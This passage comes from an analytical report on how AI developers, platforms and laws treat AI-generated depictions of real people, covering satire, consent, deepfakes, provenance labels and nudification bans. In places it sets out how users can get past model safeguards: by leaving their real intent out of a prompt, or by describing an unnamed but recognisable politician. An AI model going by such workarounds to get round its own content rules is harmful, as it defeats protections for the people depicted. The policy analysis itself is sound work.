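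So an intent test applies, but only to intent that the user volunteers. Someone who asks for a picture of a senator in handcuffs "so people think she's been arrested" has given the model a reason to refuse, which they could have avoided by leaving out the last clause. The test therefore catches people who are careless or honest about their purpose and misses those who think to hide it.

Asking users about their intent would not help the model tell a hoaxer from a satirist, because both would answer "satire". OpenAI makes a similar point about political persuasion. In its example, a user asks the model to change his vote with arguments tailored to a 41-year-old father of two daughters. The model should offer only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule against tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

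The model can still infer purpose from the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a monitor, a separate model that checks inputs and finished pictures and is trained to reason about "prompt intent and content policies". In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the description of the monitor mentioned only content policies. OpenAI therefore seems to be giving intent more weight in its filters, though it still doesn't ask users about it.

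In the remaining passage, OpenAI notes that many violations of its usage policies, such as spam and scams, depend on how people use content after it is generated. It considers these hard to address through the model's behaviour and handles them mainly at "a system level", which includes monitoring for unusual activity, blocking requests and acting against accounts. This approach is reasonable for B, where the harm depends on the caption and the audience. But a developer that suspends an account may still be unable to recall a picture that has already spread.

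The *Model Spec* takes a similar approach to permission. In a passage mostly about translating or summarising material that users supply, OpenAI tells the model to assume that the user has the right to provide it, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge. The same difficulty arises with photographs, since a holiday snapshot doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to an edit. If the model extends the same trust to photographs, the strict consent rule for uploads depends mostly on the user's promise. For C, the subject matter is probably a better ground for refusal than missing consent. OpenAI says it would ban sexual deepfakes even if it allowed erotica for adults, although a bikini picture may fall just outside that ban.

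The *Model Spec* also has a distribution test that applies when a user makes a request. The model may write political content for a broad audience, including content about a particular politician, but not material designed to manipulate specific people or demographic groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model can apply this test without access to where the text will go, because a user who wants tailored text has to describe the target in the prompt.

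### Anthropic's rule about public figures

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, the instructions it places before every conversation. Under the September 2026 prompt, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude may write creative content about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". It also avoids persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to them. The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), already contained this rule in nearly the same words.

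The quoted words come in a sentence about creative writing, and elsewhere in the prompt Anthropic tells Claude that it can discuss virtually any topic factually. The sensible reading is that Claude can summarise a senator's voting record but should avoid writing a comic monologue for the senator. Without that context, the quoted words would also forbid a biography.

This rule depends on the person's identity, not on whether the user means well, whether anyone will publish the text or whether the senator minds. Anthropic gives no reason for it in the prompt, but such a rule is attractive because an invented quotation in ordinary type looks exactly like a real one. Viewers can see from a cartoonist's lines that a picture isn't a photograph, but once somebody copies a paragraph out of a comic monologue, readers can't tell from its appearance that a model made it up. They can sometimes tell from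 absurd content, but that isn't a dependable signal in politics.

The rule is also easy to apply when a request arrives, because the name is usually in the prompt. Some cases are borderline, such as a local councillor or a teenager who went viral once, but deciding them is easier than guessing a user's motives.

The part about quotations adds a condition on the type of writing. Claude already avoids creative writing about public figures, so this part matters for persuasive writing that isn't creative in the usual sense, such as a newspaper column or fundraising letter with a made-up quotation from a minister. Anthropic's condition is an intent test that a model can use, because the model can tell from a text whether it is meant to persuade, without knowing what the author plans to do with it.

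The rule heavily restricts satirists. Comedians have always put words into politicians' mouths, and readers have no trouble with a column written as a president's diary of a week of tantrums. The clause also reverses the usual allowance for mocking public figures. It applies to a comic story about a head of government but not to an identical story about the user's neighbour, who is less able to answer back. Other instructions or Claude's training may still protect the neighbour.

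The word "named" also leaves a gap in the clause on public figures. A user could ask for a story about an unnamed president who is easy to identify by details such as hair, habits and hotels. Anthropic closed the equivalent gap for copyrighted characters in the same September prompt. Claude should judge what the finished picture would show, not only what the user names, so when a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, it should recognise Sonic from the description and draw something else. The clause on public figures contains no such instruction. That may be deliberate, since thinly disguised politicians are an old and useful form of satire, and readers can tell from the disguise that they are reading fiction.

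### Requests A, B and F under the two sets of rules

Three of the six requests show how far the rules diverge. The table applies the published wording and assumes that the politician has not consented.

| Request | OpenAI, typed prompt | OpenAI, uploaded photo | Anthropic's September prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ink caricature of a head of government as a baby | Passes the likeness clause; fails if the politician has opted out or the picture is for a campaign | Fails without explicit consent | No specific rule, because the clause on public figures concerns writing |
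| B: photorealistic arrest, "satire" | Fails the likeness clause unless a label removes the confusion; the opt-out and campaign limits also apply | Fails without explicit consent | No specific rule; the prompt discusses only pictures that Claude draws with code |
| F: monologue of invented quotations by a named senator | Outside the likeness clause; fails if defamatory, deceptive or an impersonation | Does not arise | Claude should avoid it |

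OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules disagree most clearly on F. A user who wants the monologue as an obvious joke has a good chance of getting it under OpenAI's rules, since the model should assume good intentions and no clause bans invented quotations as such. The same user should expect Claude to decline in Anthropic's own apps. The rules differ less if the senator's invented words include a confession to a crime, because OpenAI bans defamation, though its model would still have to recognise that readers might take the confession as a factual claim.

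The ink drawing in A is the least deceptive of the three requests, yet OpenAI's opt-out and consent rules can still block it. Only one of the clauses a user must satisfy depends on realism. Critics who fault AI companies for relying on realism are therefore only partly right about OpenAI, whose rules on uploads apply regardless of realism.

### How far the written rules predict behaviour

OpenAI warns against reading its documents as descriptions of how its models behave. It acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models don't yet fully reflect the text and that the public version may leave out some details. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, likewise presents the document as a target. Anthropic's verb "avoids" is softer than the "NEVER" in its child-safety rules, and the wording doesn't show how often Claude declines a comic monologue.

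The rules also depend on the product. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. A satire website that uses the API can write its own instructions. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its usage policies, so a request that is unacceptable from an ordinary user could be acceptable from a partner.

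A company may also interpret a rule more broadly than its text suggests. In the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI mentions convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual imagery of real people, and says "such images violate our usage policies", without repeating the condition about consent. Elsewhere, the card lists religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among things to guard against, without mentioning realism. If the filters follow those descriptions, they may block pictures that the published likeness clause allows.

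Outsiders can't easily tell which rule caused a refusal. OpenAI checks a request before generation, checks the inputs again, and then checks the finished picture. A caricature request may fail because of the opt-out list, a cautious filter or a mistake, and each would require a different complaint.

OpenAI designed the prompts in its published safety tests to produce images that break its rules, so the tests measure how often such images get through. They don't help much in estimating how often the system refuses harmless cartoons. To measure that, someone would have to send it a large number of harmless cartoon requests.

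## What the platforms that spread the content allow

Platforms can judge a depiction by its caption, the account that posted it, its audience and any complaints, information that a generator's developer usually lacks. They can also label a file or show it to fewer people, which are milder steps than refusal. Platforms generally use realism to decide what needs a label, while removal mostly depends on other factors, such as sexual content, fraud, harassment or a complaint.

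The table uses TikTok's 2024 community guidelines and X's 2023 policy on synthetic media. Both companies have since reorganised their rules.

| Platform | Main triggers | Remedies | Satire | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic AI content; a complaint from the person shown | Label; removal after a complaint | Still needs a label, but counts against removal | Can complain like anyone else |
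| Meta | Realistic video or audio; high risk of deceiving the public; sexual content; scams | Label or removal | Meta has treated comedy as a reason not to label | Less protection from non-sexual fakes |
| TikTok (2024) | Realistic AI content; misleading depictions; private people shown without permission | Label or removal | A general public-interest exception | No false endorsements, political statements or crimes |
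| X (2023) | Deceptive alteration that is likely to cause harm | Label, reduced reach or removal | Exempt unless it causes significant confusion | No separate rule |

TikTok's 2024 guidelines were the most specific about what a misleading fake may not show. X's policy relied more on context, including whether the user had shared the file deceptively. X separately bans sexual images of people who haven't consented. Its limits on its own generator, Grok, don't apply to pictures that people make elsewhere.

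### YouTube's labels and likeness complaints

YouTube's disclosure rule depends on realism. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare photorealistic AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Its examples include a public figure admitting to a theft and a real person being arrested. Creators don't have to declare a video of someone riding a unicorn, a beauty filter or a voiceover in a clone of their own voice. YouTube lists no exemption for satire, so a realistic satirical video of a real person should get the same label as a hoax.

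YouTube doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money because it has an AI label, so honest creators lose little by disclosing. If a creator doesn't disclose, YouTube may add a label after reading provenance data in the file or detecting AI with its own systems. The stated penalties, which include removal, are for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose, so someone who posts a single effective fake may face nothing more than a label added late.

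The person shown in a video usually has to complain to get it taken down as a misuse of their likeness. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*, YouTube considers whether the content is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether viewers could uniquely identify the person. It also makes exceptions for parody and satire. A label presumably makes removal less likely, which gives satirists a reason to disclose that they used AI.

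People can't complain about videos they never see, so YouTube has built a search tool for them. YouTube describes the process roughly like this:

1. An adult enrols with a government ID and a short video of their own face.
2. YouTube builds a template from that video and from the person's own uploads.
3. The system scans each newly uploaded video once for faces that match an enrolled person, and discards the data on every other face.
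4. The person reviews the matches and can request removal, make a copyright claim or leave the video up.

YouTube's tool matches faces but can't reliably distinguish fake ones from real ones, so it sometimes returns genuine clips. People can't have those removed under the privacy rules. The tool doesn't match voices yet, although YouTube planned to add audio during 2026.

YouTube quickly widened access to its likeness detection tool this year. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported that the company opened a pilot in March for officials, candidates and journalists but declined to say who was in it, even when a reporter asked about President Trump. In April, celebrities became eligible whether or not they had a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May, Android Authority's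 *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that everyone over 18 would get access within weeks. The tool remains experimental and is unavailable in some countries.

This arrangement protects satire better than OpenAI's opt-out list does, because a politician has to object to a particular video and YouTube makes the decision. But thousands of people may watch the fake before YouTube decides. The classmate in C can't use the tool if she is fifteen, because minors can't enrol.

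### What Meta labels and what it removes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they have created or altered digitally. It reserves its "High Risk AI" label for content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. Realism alone isn't enough for removal, which requires a breach of some other rule:

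- Misinformation has to be likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.
- Intimate imagery has to meet three conditions. It is non-commercial and from a private setting, it shows someone nearly nude, sexually active or in a suggestive pose, and there is some sign that the person didn't consent to sharing it.
- Meta bans "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" whether or not the target complains. This could cover the pencil sketch of a colleague.
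- Private adults can report "unwanted manipulated imagery" of themselves, but adult public figures can't use this rule.
- Scammers may not use a famous person's image to defraud people, though Meta enforces this against individual posts only when reviewers escalate them.

Meta says the rule on manipulated imagery covers changes to how a person looks, but not invented conduct (Oversight Board, *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026). A private person could therefore use it against a photo that makes their nose bigger, but not against a fake video of them confessing to a crime.

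### The Oversight Board on how a fake was made

Most public information about how Meta applies these rules comes from the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up in 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations.

In February 2024 the Board ruled on a video of President Biden that someone had edited to make an innocent gesture look like groping. According to AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024), the original footage showed Biden giving his granddaughter an "I voted" sticker. Meta's rule on manipulated video then covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say something they hadn't. The Biden video showed an action and was made with ordinary editing, so the Board let it stay up, but it called the policy "incoherent". It wanted Meta to focus on the harm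 a fake could do, regardless of the software used to make it.

Two years later the Board seemed to move the other way. After an AI video about the Israeli city of Haifa circulated during the conflict with Iran, the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* urged Meta to write separate rules for AI content. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different remedies. A label saying that AI made a video has to depend on how the video was made, but that is a poor reason to remove one doctored video and leave up another that does the same damage.

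### Consent and sexual images

Labels do little to help someone shown in a sexual deepfake. In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board decided that two explicit AI images, resembling public figures from India and the United States, should both have come down. The Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta's Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* rejects labelling because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images. This reasoning is close to Story and Jenkins's view that a fake can wrong someone even when nobody believes it. The decision also means that fame doesn't reduce a person's protection against sexual deepfakes.

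A harder case followed in June 2026, involving an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user reported that it was an AI impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta left the video up for adults, saying it had no sign that the woman was a real person because she hadn't reported the video herself. Meta said the video would have broken its rule on intimate imagery if she had.

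The Oversight Board overruled Meta in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, deciding that AI-made impersonation is "non-consensual by default". This is better than requiring proof that the person didn't consent, but moderators still have to establish that the video impersonates a real person, and a video of an invented woman may look the same. The Board would have them check captions and comments. It also wants users to be able to nominate friends or relatives to report on their behalf. Meta worries about false reports against images that consenting adults have shared, which is a fair concern about reports from strangers but a much weaker one about reports from people the user has chosen.

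The Board considered recommending face matching like YouTube's, but decided against it because of the risks of surveillance, bias and harm to privacy. That decision is a loss for private people such as the woman in the Instagram case, who no longer had an account from which to notice or report anything.

### Satire and context

In September 2026 the Board ruled on a deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland. The video, posted the previous November, showed her welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women". According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), Meta didn't think the video needed a label because it seemed intended as comedy and so was unlikely to deceive the public. Meta also pointed to the low engagement and the absence of an imminent election or crisis.

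Meta's reading of the video as satire was weak, given the information it had. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) describes the post as an album whose caption accused the councillor, without evidence, of tax evasion. The album also included an apparently genuine photograph that named her and other protesters. Meta thought the joke lay in reversing her public position, but viewers have to know a politician's position to recognise the reversal, and few people would know a local councillor's, though many would know Donald Trump's.

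In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a majority of the Oversight Board ordered the video's removal as hate speech against refugees. The majority concluded that the deception alone would have justified only a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, while another would have removed the video as misinformation. The grounds for removal therefore had little to do with the councillor. If the fake had shown her promising to double council tax, it would probably have stayed up with a label under the majority's reasoning.

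On the same day, the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI video of a young Muslim woman who had campaigned on women's health. The video showed her as a newly appointed health official, exercising absurdly and giving diet advice while eating junk food. Meta had found no explicit insult about her appearance, and she hadn't reported the video herself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), the Board found that the video broke the bullying policy and recommended extending the rule on manipulated imagery to cover false words and conduct. That would close the gap for private people, but they would still have to find the fakes first if Meta continues to require them to report the fakes themselves.

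The Board made nine recommendations across the two cases, including reducing the reach of "high risk" content and adding a warning screen that viewers must click through. Meta had 60 days to respond, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

The Board also has a case about an AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar in an exaggerated rage about campaign robocalls. Hundreds of users had reported the video, but Meta again decided that apparent comedy needed no label, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, argued in a comment to the Board that satirical intent shouldn't exempt AI content from labels. The fact-checkers have the better argument on labels, since Meta wouldn't have to decide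 whether something is funny before adding one.

### How information about origin reaches the platform

Platforms could label more fakes if files came with reliable information about their origin. Three kinds of provenance signal carry this information, and they fail in different ways.

C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) metadata is a signed record attached to a file. The generator's software notes which tool made the file, adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents and signs the result. A platform that receives the intact file can check the signature, compare the fingerprint and show a label. Taking a screenshot or re-encoding the file can remove this record because it creates a new file.

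SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, is a pattern in the image itself, so it can pass into a screenshot. The company designed it to withstand ordinary compression and cropping, though heavy editing can still damage it. Its main drawback is that it only helps if someone runs the right detector. Any viewer can read a visible mark, which also stays in a screenshot, but a user can crop it out or paint over it.

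Combining them makes sense, and OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and SynthID in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. Platforms still have to check for these signals. Meta told the Board that it was not detecting C2PA metadata in videos at scale when the Instagram impersonation appeared in September 2025. The Board was also concerned that Meta applied the standard inconsistently, even to output from its own AI tools, as Weatherbed reports in *Meta’s deepfake moderation isn’t good enough, says Oversight Board*.

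Even perfect provenance data can't show whether the maker was joking or the person shown consented. For sexual images, the Board wants such data to support a presumption that consent is missing, but it accepts that a user's own AI disclosure, without other clues, may suggest that the image shows no real person. Moderators therefore need to know who is shown before they can interpret evidence that an image is AI-generated.

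### Requests B and E once somebody posts them

Suppose the user in B puts the photorealistic arrest into a YouTube video. The user must disclose it, because YouTube lists a fake arrest of a real person as an example of content that requires disclosure, and writing "satire" in the title doesn't change that. Once disclosed, the video should stay up unless the politician complains. YouTube would then weigh the realism against the label and the satirical purpose, and the user would have a reasonable chance of keeping the video up.

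On Facebook, Meta's disclosure duty covers video and audio, so it doesn't seem to apply to a still picture. As a public figure, the politician can't invoke the rule on manipulated imagery. Meta would probably leave the picture up, and whether it added a "High Risk AI" label would depend on the timing, the likely reach and how seriously it took the word "satire". The majority in the councillor case was stricter about labels but would presumably leave the picture up too.

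X's 2023 policy could have treated two copies of B differently. The original, with an obvious joke in the caption, would have fit the exemption for satire. A stranger who reposted it as breaking news would have been sharing it deceptively, and might have had to delete the repost.

E, the campaign parody in a candidate's cloned voice, also needs disclosure on YouTube, and the creator must use the upload setting even if the clip contains a small caption. If the candidate's face doesn't appear, likeness detection won't find the clip, so someone has to hear it and recognise the voice. Meta's duty also applies to E because the voice is realistic. An approaching election makes a "High Risk AI" label more likely, though Meta's past treatment of comedy suggests it may not apply one. TikTok's 2024 guidelines were the least favourable to E, since they barred misleading fakes in which a public figure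 takes a political position. Under that rule, E's treatment would depend on whether the small caption was enough to stop the clip from misleading people.

### Whether anyone enforces the rules

In the cases of the councillor, the campaigner and the woman on Instagram, users reported the posts and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed them. After the Board chose the cases, Meta's specialists examined all three posts and still found no violation. So Meta has at least two problems: reports don't reach human reviewers, and its specialists apply the rules more narrowly than the Board does.

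These cases can't show how often Meta gets it wrong, because the Board picks disputes that raise important questions. In the councillor case, the majority asked Meta to publish more data on when it applies AI labels, and one minority thought it applies few in practice. The Oversight Board (2026) had already warned in the Haifa case that labelling depended too heavily on users' disclosure and on specialist reviews that rarely happen. Fact-checking has similar limits. In November 2025, the Board considered a manipulated protest video that about 100,000 people had seen. The video had been queued for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

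No comparable outside body publishes decisions on YouTube's likeness complaints. The policy pages give no figures for how many requests lead to removal, how often satire is the reason for a refusal, or how many fakes the matching system misses. Without these figures, nobody outside YouTube can judge whether politicians are getting legitimate jokes removed or whether private people are failing to get abuse removed.

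Platforms can fail to enforce even a clear rule. Fake celebrity endorsements used in scams are among the easiest deepfakes to condemn, since they are realistic, ill-intentioned and made without consent. Yet a gambling advert with a deepfake of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 reports on Facebook, according to The Verge's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*. The Oversight Board found that Meta's reviewers weren't "empowered" to enforce the rule against it.

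## What the statutes make decisive

The US government can now seek penalties from a platform that leaves a sexual deepfake up for more than two days after the victim complains, so enforcement no longer depends entirely on the platform. Lawmakers have mostly written separate rules for sexual images, for the use of a person's likeness and for labelling. Nearly all of these rules cover only realistic depictions, not drawings. They differ much more on whether they apply only once the picture is shared. Lawmakers have often required harm or a lack of consent instead of intent.

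### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

With the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the US Congress made it a federal crime to publish a sexual "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate picture made or altered with software that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that:

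1. the defendant knowingly published the forgery;
2. the person did not consent to its publication, and consent to its creation doesn't count;
3. the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
4. what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
5. the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

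The crime therefore requires realism, distribution and a lack of consent. It does not require intent to harm, so someone who posts a forgery as a joke can go to prison for up to two years if it harms the woman in it.

When the person depicted is a minor, prosecutors need not prove harm or lack of consent, but they must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Making intent decisive here is odd, because developers and platforms treat it as irrelevant when children are involved. The gap is probably small in practice, because older federal laws on child sexual abuse material still apply, and one of them covers obscene drawings.

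Posting the pencil sketch of a named colleague isn't a crime under this part of the Act, even if the person who posts it means to humiliate her and succeeds, because nobody would confuse the sketch with a photograph. The same is true of an explicit cartoon, however recognisable the face. A narrow definition is easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it leaves out the harm that Story and Jenkins describe, which doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

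The words "as a whole" may exclude some photorealistic pictures too. In an AI-generated nude of a senator riding a dragon, for example, her face and body could look real, but no reasonable person would think the picture authentic. A defendant could make a similar argument, though not necessarily a winning one, about an ordinary fake with a large "AI-generated" stamp across it.

The Act has no exception for satire. The requirement about public concern offers some protection, since a defendant could argue that a sexual picture comments on something a politician has done. The subject's fame alone doesn't seem to make a picture a matter of public concern. In June 2026 federal agents seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, including heads of state, first ladies and legislators, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain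 Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A judge had found probable cause to believe that the sites were breaking the Act, but that is a low standard, and the sites' pictures of entertainers and athletes might have met it without those of politicians.

The Act also applies to some unpublished pictures. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress someone is a separate crime, punishable by up to 18 months in prison if the forgery shows an adult and up to 30 months if it shows a minor.

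Prosecutors have used the law at least once against an individual. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The US Department of Justice says in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. A court later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Publishing a forgery carries at most two or three years, so the other crimes probably account for most of that sentence. The case doesn't show how courts will treat someone who only posts a deepfake of an ex.

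### The 48-hour removal duty

The same Act separately gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to take down an intimate picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person shown, or someone they authorise, must sign the request, identify the picture and state in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' content, and to any that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not to email.

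Congress worded the removal duty more broadly than the crime. It applies to an "intimate visual depiction" published without consent, and the removal section doesn't repeat the conditions about indistinguishability, public concern or harm. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the duty may therefore cover more content than the criminal offences. For example, the subject of an explicit drawing could plausibly demand its removal even though the person who posted it committed no crime under the Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, gives only real images and "digital forgeries" as examples in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), so it isn't clear that the agency would pursue a platform over a drawing.

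Platforms have good reasons to remove pictures when in doubt. Since 19 May 2026 they have faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation for leaving up something they should have removed. If they take down lawful material in good faith, the Act protects them from liability, and it sets no penalty for people who send false requests. The law firm ZwillGen points out that disputes about consent can be complicated, since someone may say they never agreed, changed their mind, or agreed to a narrower use. The statute doesn't specify how much evidence a platform needs or how far it must investigate. Most platforms will presumably believe the complainant. In the case of the sexualised Instagram impersonation, by contrast, Meta did nothing because the woman herself hadn't reported the video.

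In May 2026 the FTC also warned 12 companies that run "nudify" tools, which generate nude images from pictures of clothed people. The agency objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal of the images. It could not object to the tools themselves, because the Act does not forbid making the pictures. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged people to report platforms that missed the deadline.

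According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, the Act doesn't expressly give victims a right to sue, and it is unsettled whether a 2022 law that lets people sue over real intimate images also covers forgeries.

The DEFIANCE bill would let victims sue people who share sexual deepfakes, or who make them in order to share them. It uses nearly the same "indistinguishable" definition, but adds that a picture can still be a forgery if it carries a label or disclaimer, such as an "AI-generated" stamp. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026. The House had not voted on it by the end of that month.

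### Making a picture without sharing it

In England and Wales, it is a crime to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, even if the maker never shares it. The online-safety charity SWGfL says the offence has applied since 6 February 2026, and that Scotland and Northern Ireland were still considering similar laws. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a person commits the offence by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of someone who doesn't consent, without reasonably believing that they do. Asking someone else to make the image is a separate offence, even if the image is never made and wherever in the world the other person is.

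A user who generates a nude of a colleague and deletes it an hour later has still committed a crime. The law is therefore close to Benn's position that making such an image is itself wrong. Parliament has also taken a side on the pervert's dilemma, at least for files that could leak.

The user's motive doesn't matter. "Intentionally" refers to making the image, so an admirer and a bully are equally guilty. Under the definitions in *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, a court deciding whether someone reasonably believed they had consent considers all the circumstances, including any steps they took to find out. A vague memory that she "wouldn't mind" is unlikely to be enough. People accused of requesting an image can also defend themselves by proving they had a reasonable excuse, and ministers must review within two years how that defence works.

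But realism still matters. Holder, a solicitor at Kangs, explains that the image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The pencil sketch doesn't meet that test or the American one. The picture of the senator on the dragon probably does meet it, because it appears to include a photograph of her, even if no one thinks the dragon is real.

If the person appears to be a child, other English laws apply, and some of them cover drawings and cartoons. Most countries follow a similar pattern, with laws that cover sexual images of adults only if they look realistic but don't require realism when the images show children.

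### Bans on the tools

When someone commits a crime by making content in private, it is hard to detect because the only evidence may be on their computer. Lawmakers have therefore started to regulate the software used to make it.

Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that UK ministers would ban nudification tools and planned to make the offences of creating and requesting images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, a status that puts stronger duties on online services. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the ban became part of a larger bill that received Royal Assent on 29 April. Under the Act's section on *Purported intimate image generators*, a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images".

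Those words seem to describe an app sold for undressing people, rather than a general image model that a user has tricked. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the ban more loosely, as covering tools that "can generate" such images. Almost any capable image model can do that, at least without its filters, so the difference matters to developers. Courts will apply the statute's wording. The same Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including copies, within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

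The EU has dealt with general-purpose models more explicitly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

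A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The ban is different largely because of this second situation. A developer can break it without wanting anyone to make a sexual deepfake, and one bad picture doesn't prove a breach. Regulators have to judge the whole system, including its training data, refusals, prompt filters, output checks and response to reports of abuse. This approach is sensible because nobody can verify a user's intent at request time. A developer can comply without knowing why someone wants a nude of a named classmate, as long as its system reliably won't make one.

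Purpose matters for users, who break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material, so accidentally generating a nude doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of "deployer", its term for users, also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager at home therefore probably isn't covered by this part of the ban, though the company that supplied the app is. The teenager's conduct is a matter for national criminal law. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise making and then publicly sharing sexual deepfakes if they are likely to cause serious harm, but countries have until June 2027 to comply.

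The European Union's definition of realism is better than the American one. It covers a person's face, voice or body shown in "a credible real-life manner", even if the setting is absurd or the body doesn't match the person's own. It excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body". The ban therefore covers the senator on the dragon, since the setting doesn't matter, but again excludes the pencil sketch.

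The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of a partly nude person whose intimate parts are hidden, so a clothes shop can offer virtual try-ons. It also doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more nor change the sexual activity, such as brightening the background. A service that makes intimate images with people's agreement must be able to collect and demonstrate their consent. Few other laws so specifically require a developer to check consent before making the picture.

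Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge enforcement, but many of these sites may have no office or assets in Europe, and a large fine won't deter operators who can't be found.

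Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), who writes for the website Techdirt and has no sympathy for such apps, thinks the law is badly drafted, far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

### The EU's deep fake labels

The AI Act's labelling rules cover much more than sexual images, and they don't forbid anything. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose when an image, audio clip or video is a deep fake, which the Act defines as content that resembles something real, such as a person, place or incident, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This duty kept its original date of 2 August 2026 when the EU postponed other parts of the Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Developers must also mark output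 in a machine-readable way. Jarovsky notes that a grace period on marking for systems already on the market before 2 August ended on 2 December.

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July that interpret the definition of a deep fake as a test of whether content is likely to deceive people in context. Photorealism makes content more likely to qualify but isn't decisive alone, and the maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. The test also takes in the rest of the context, including the content's message, where the maker plans to show it and what the audience there expects. Under the guidelines, an AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech is a deep fake, but a cartoon version of a picture of a historical event isn't.

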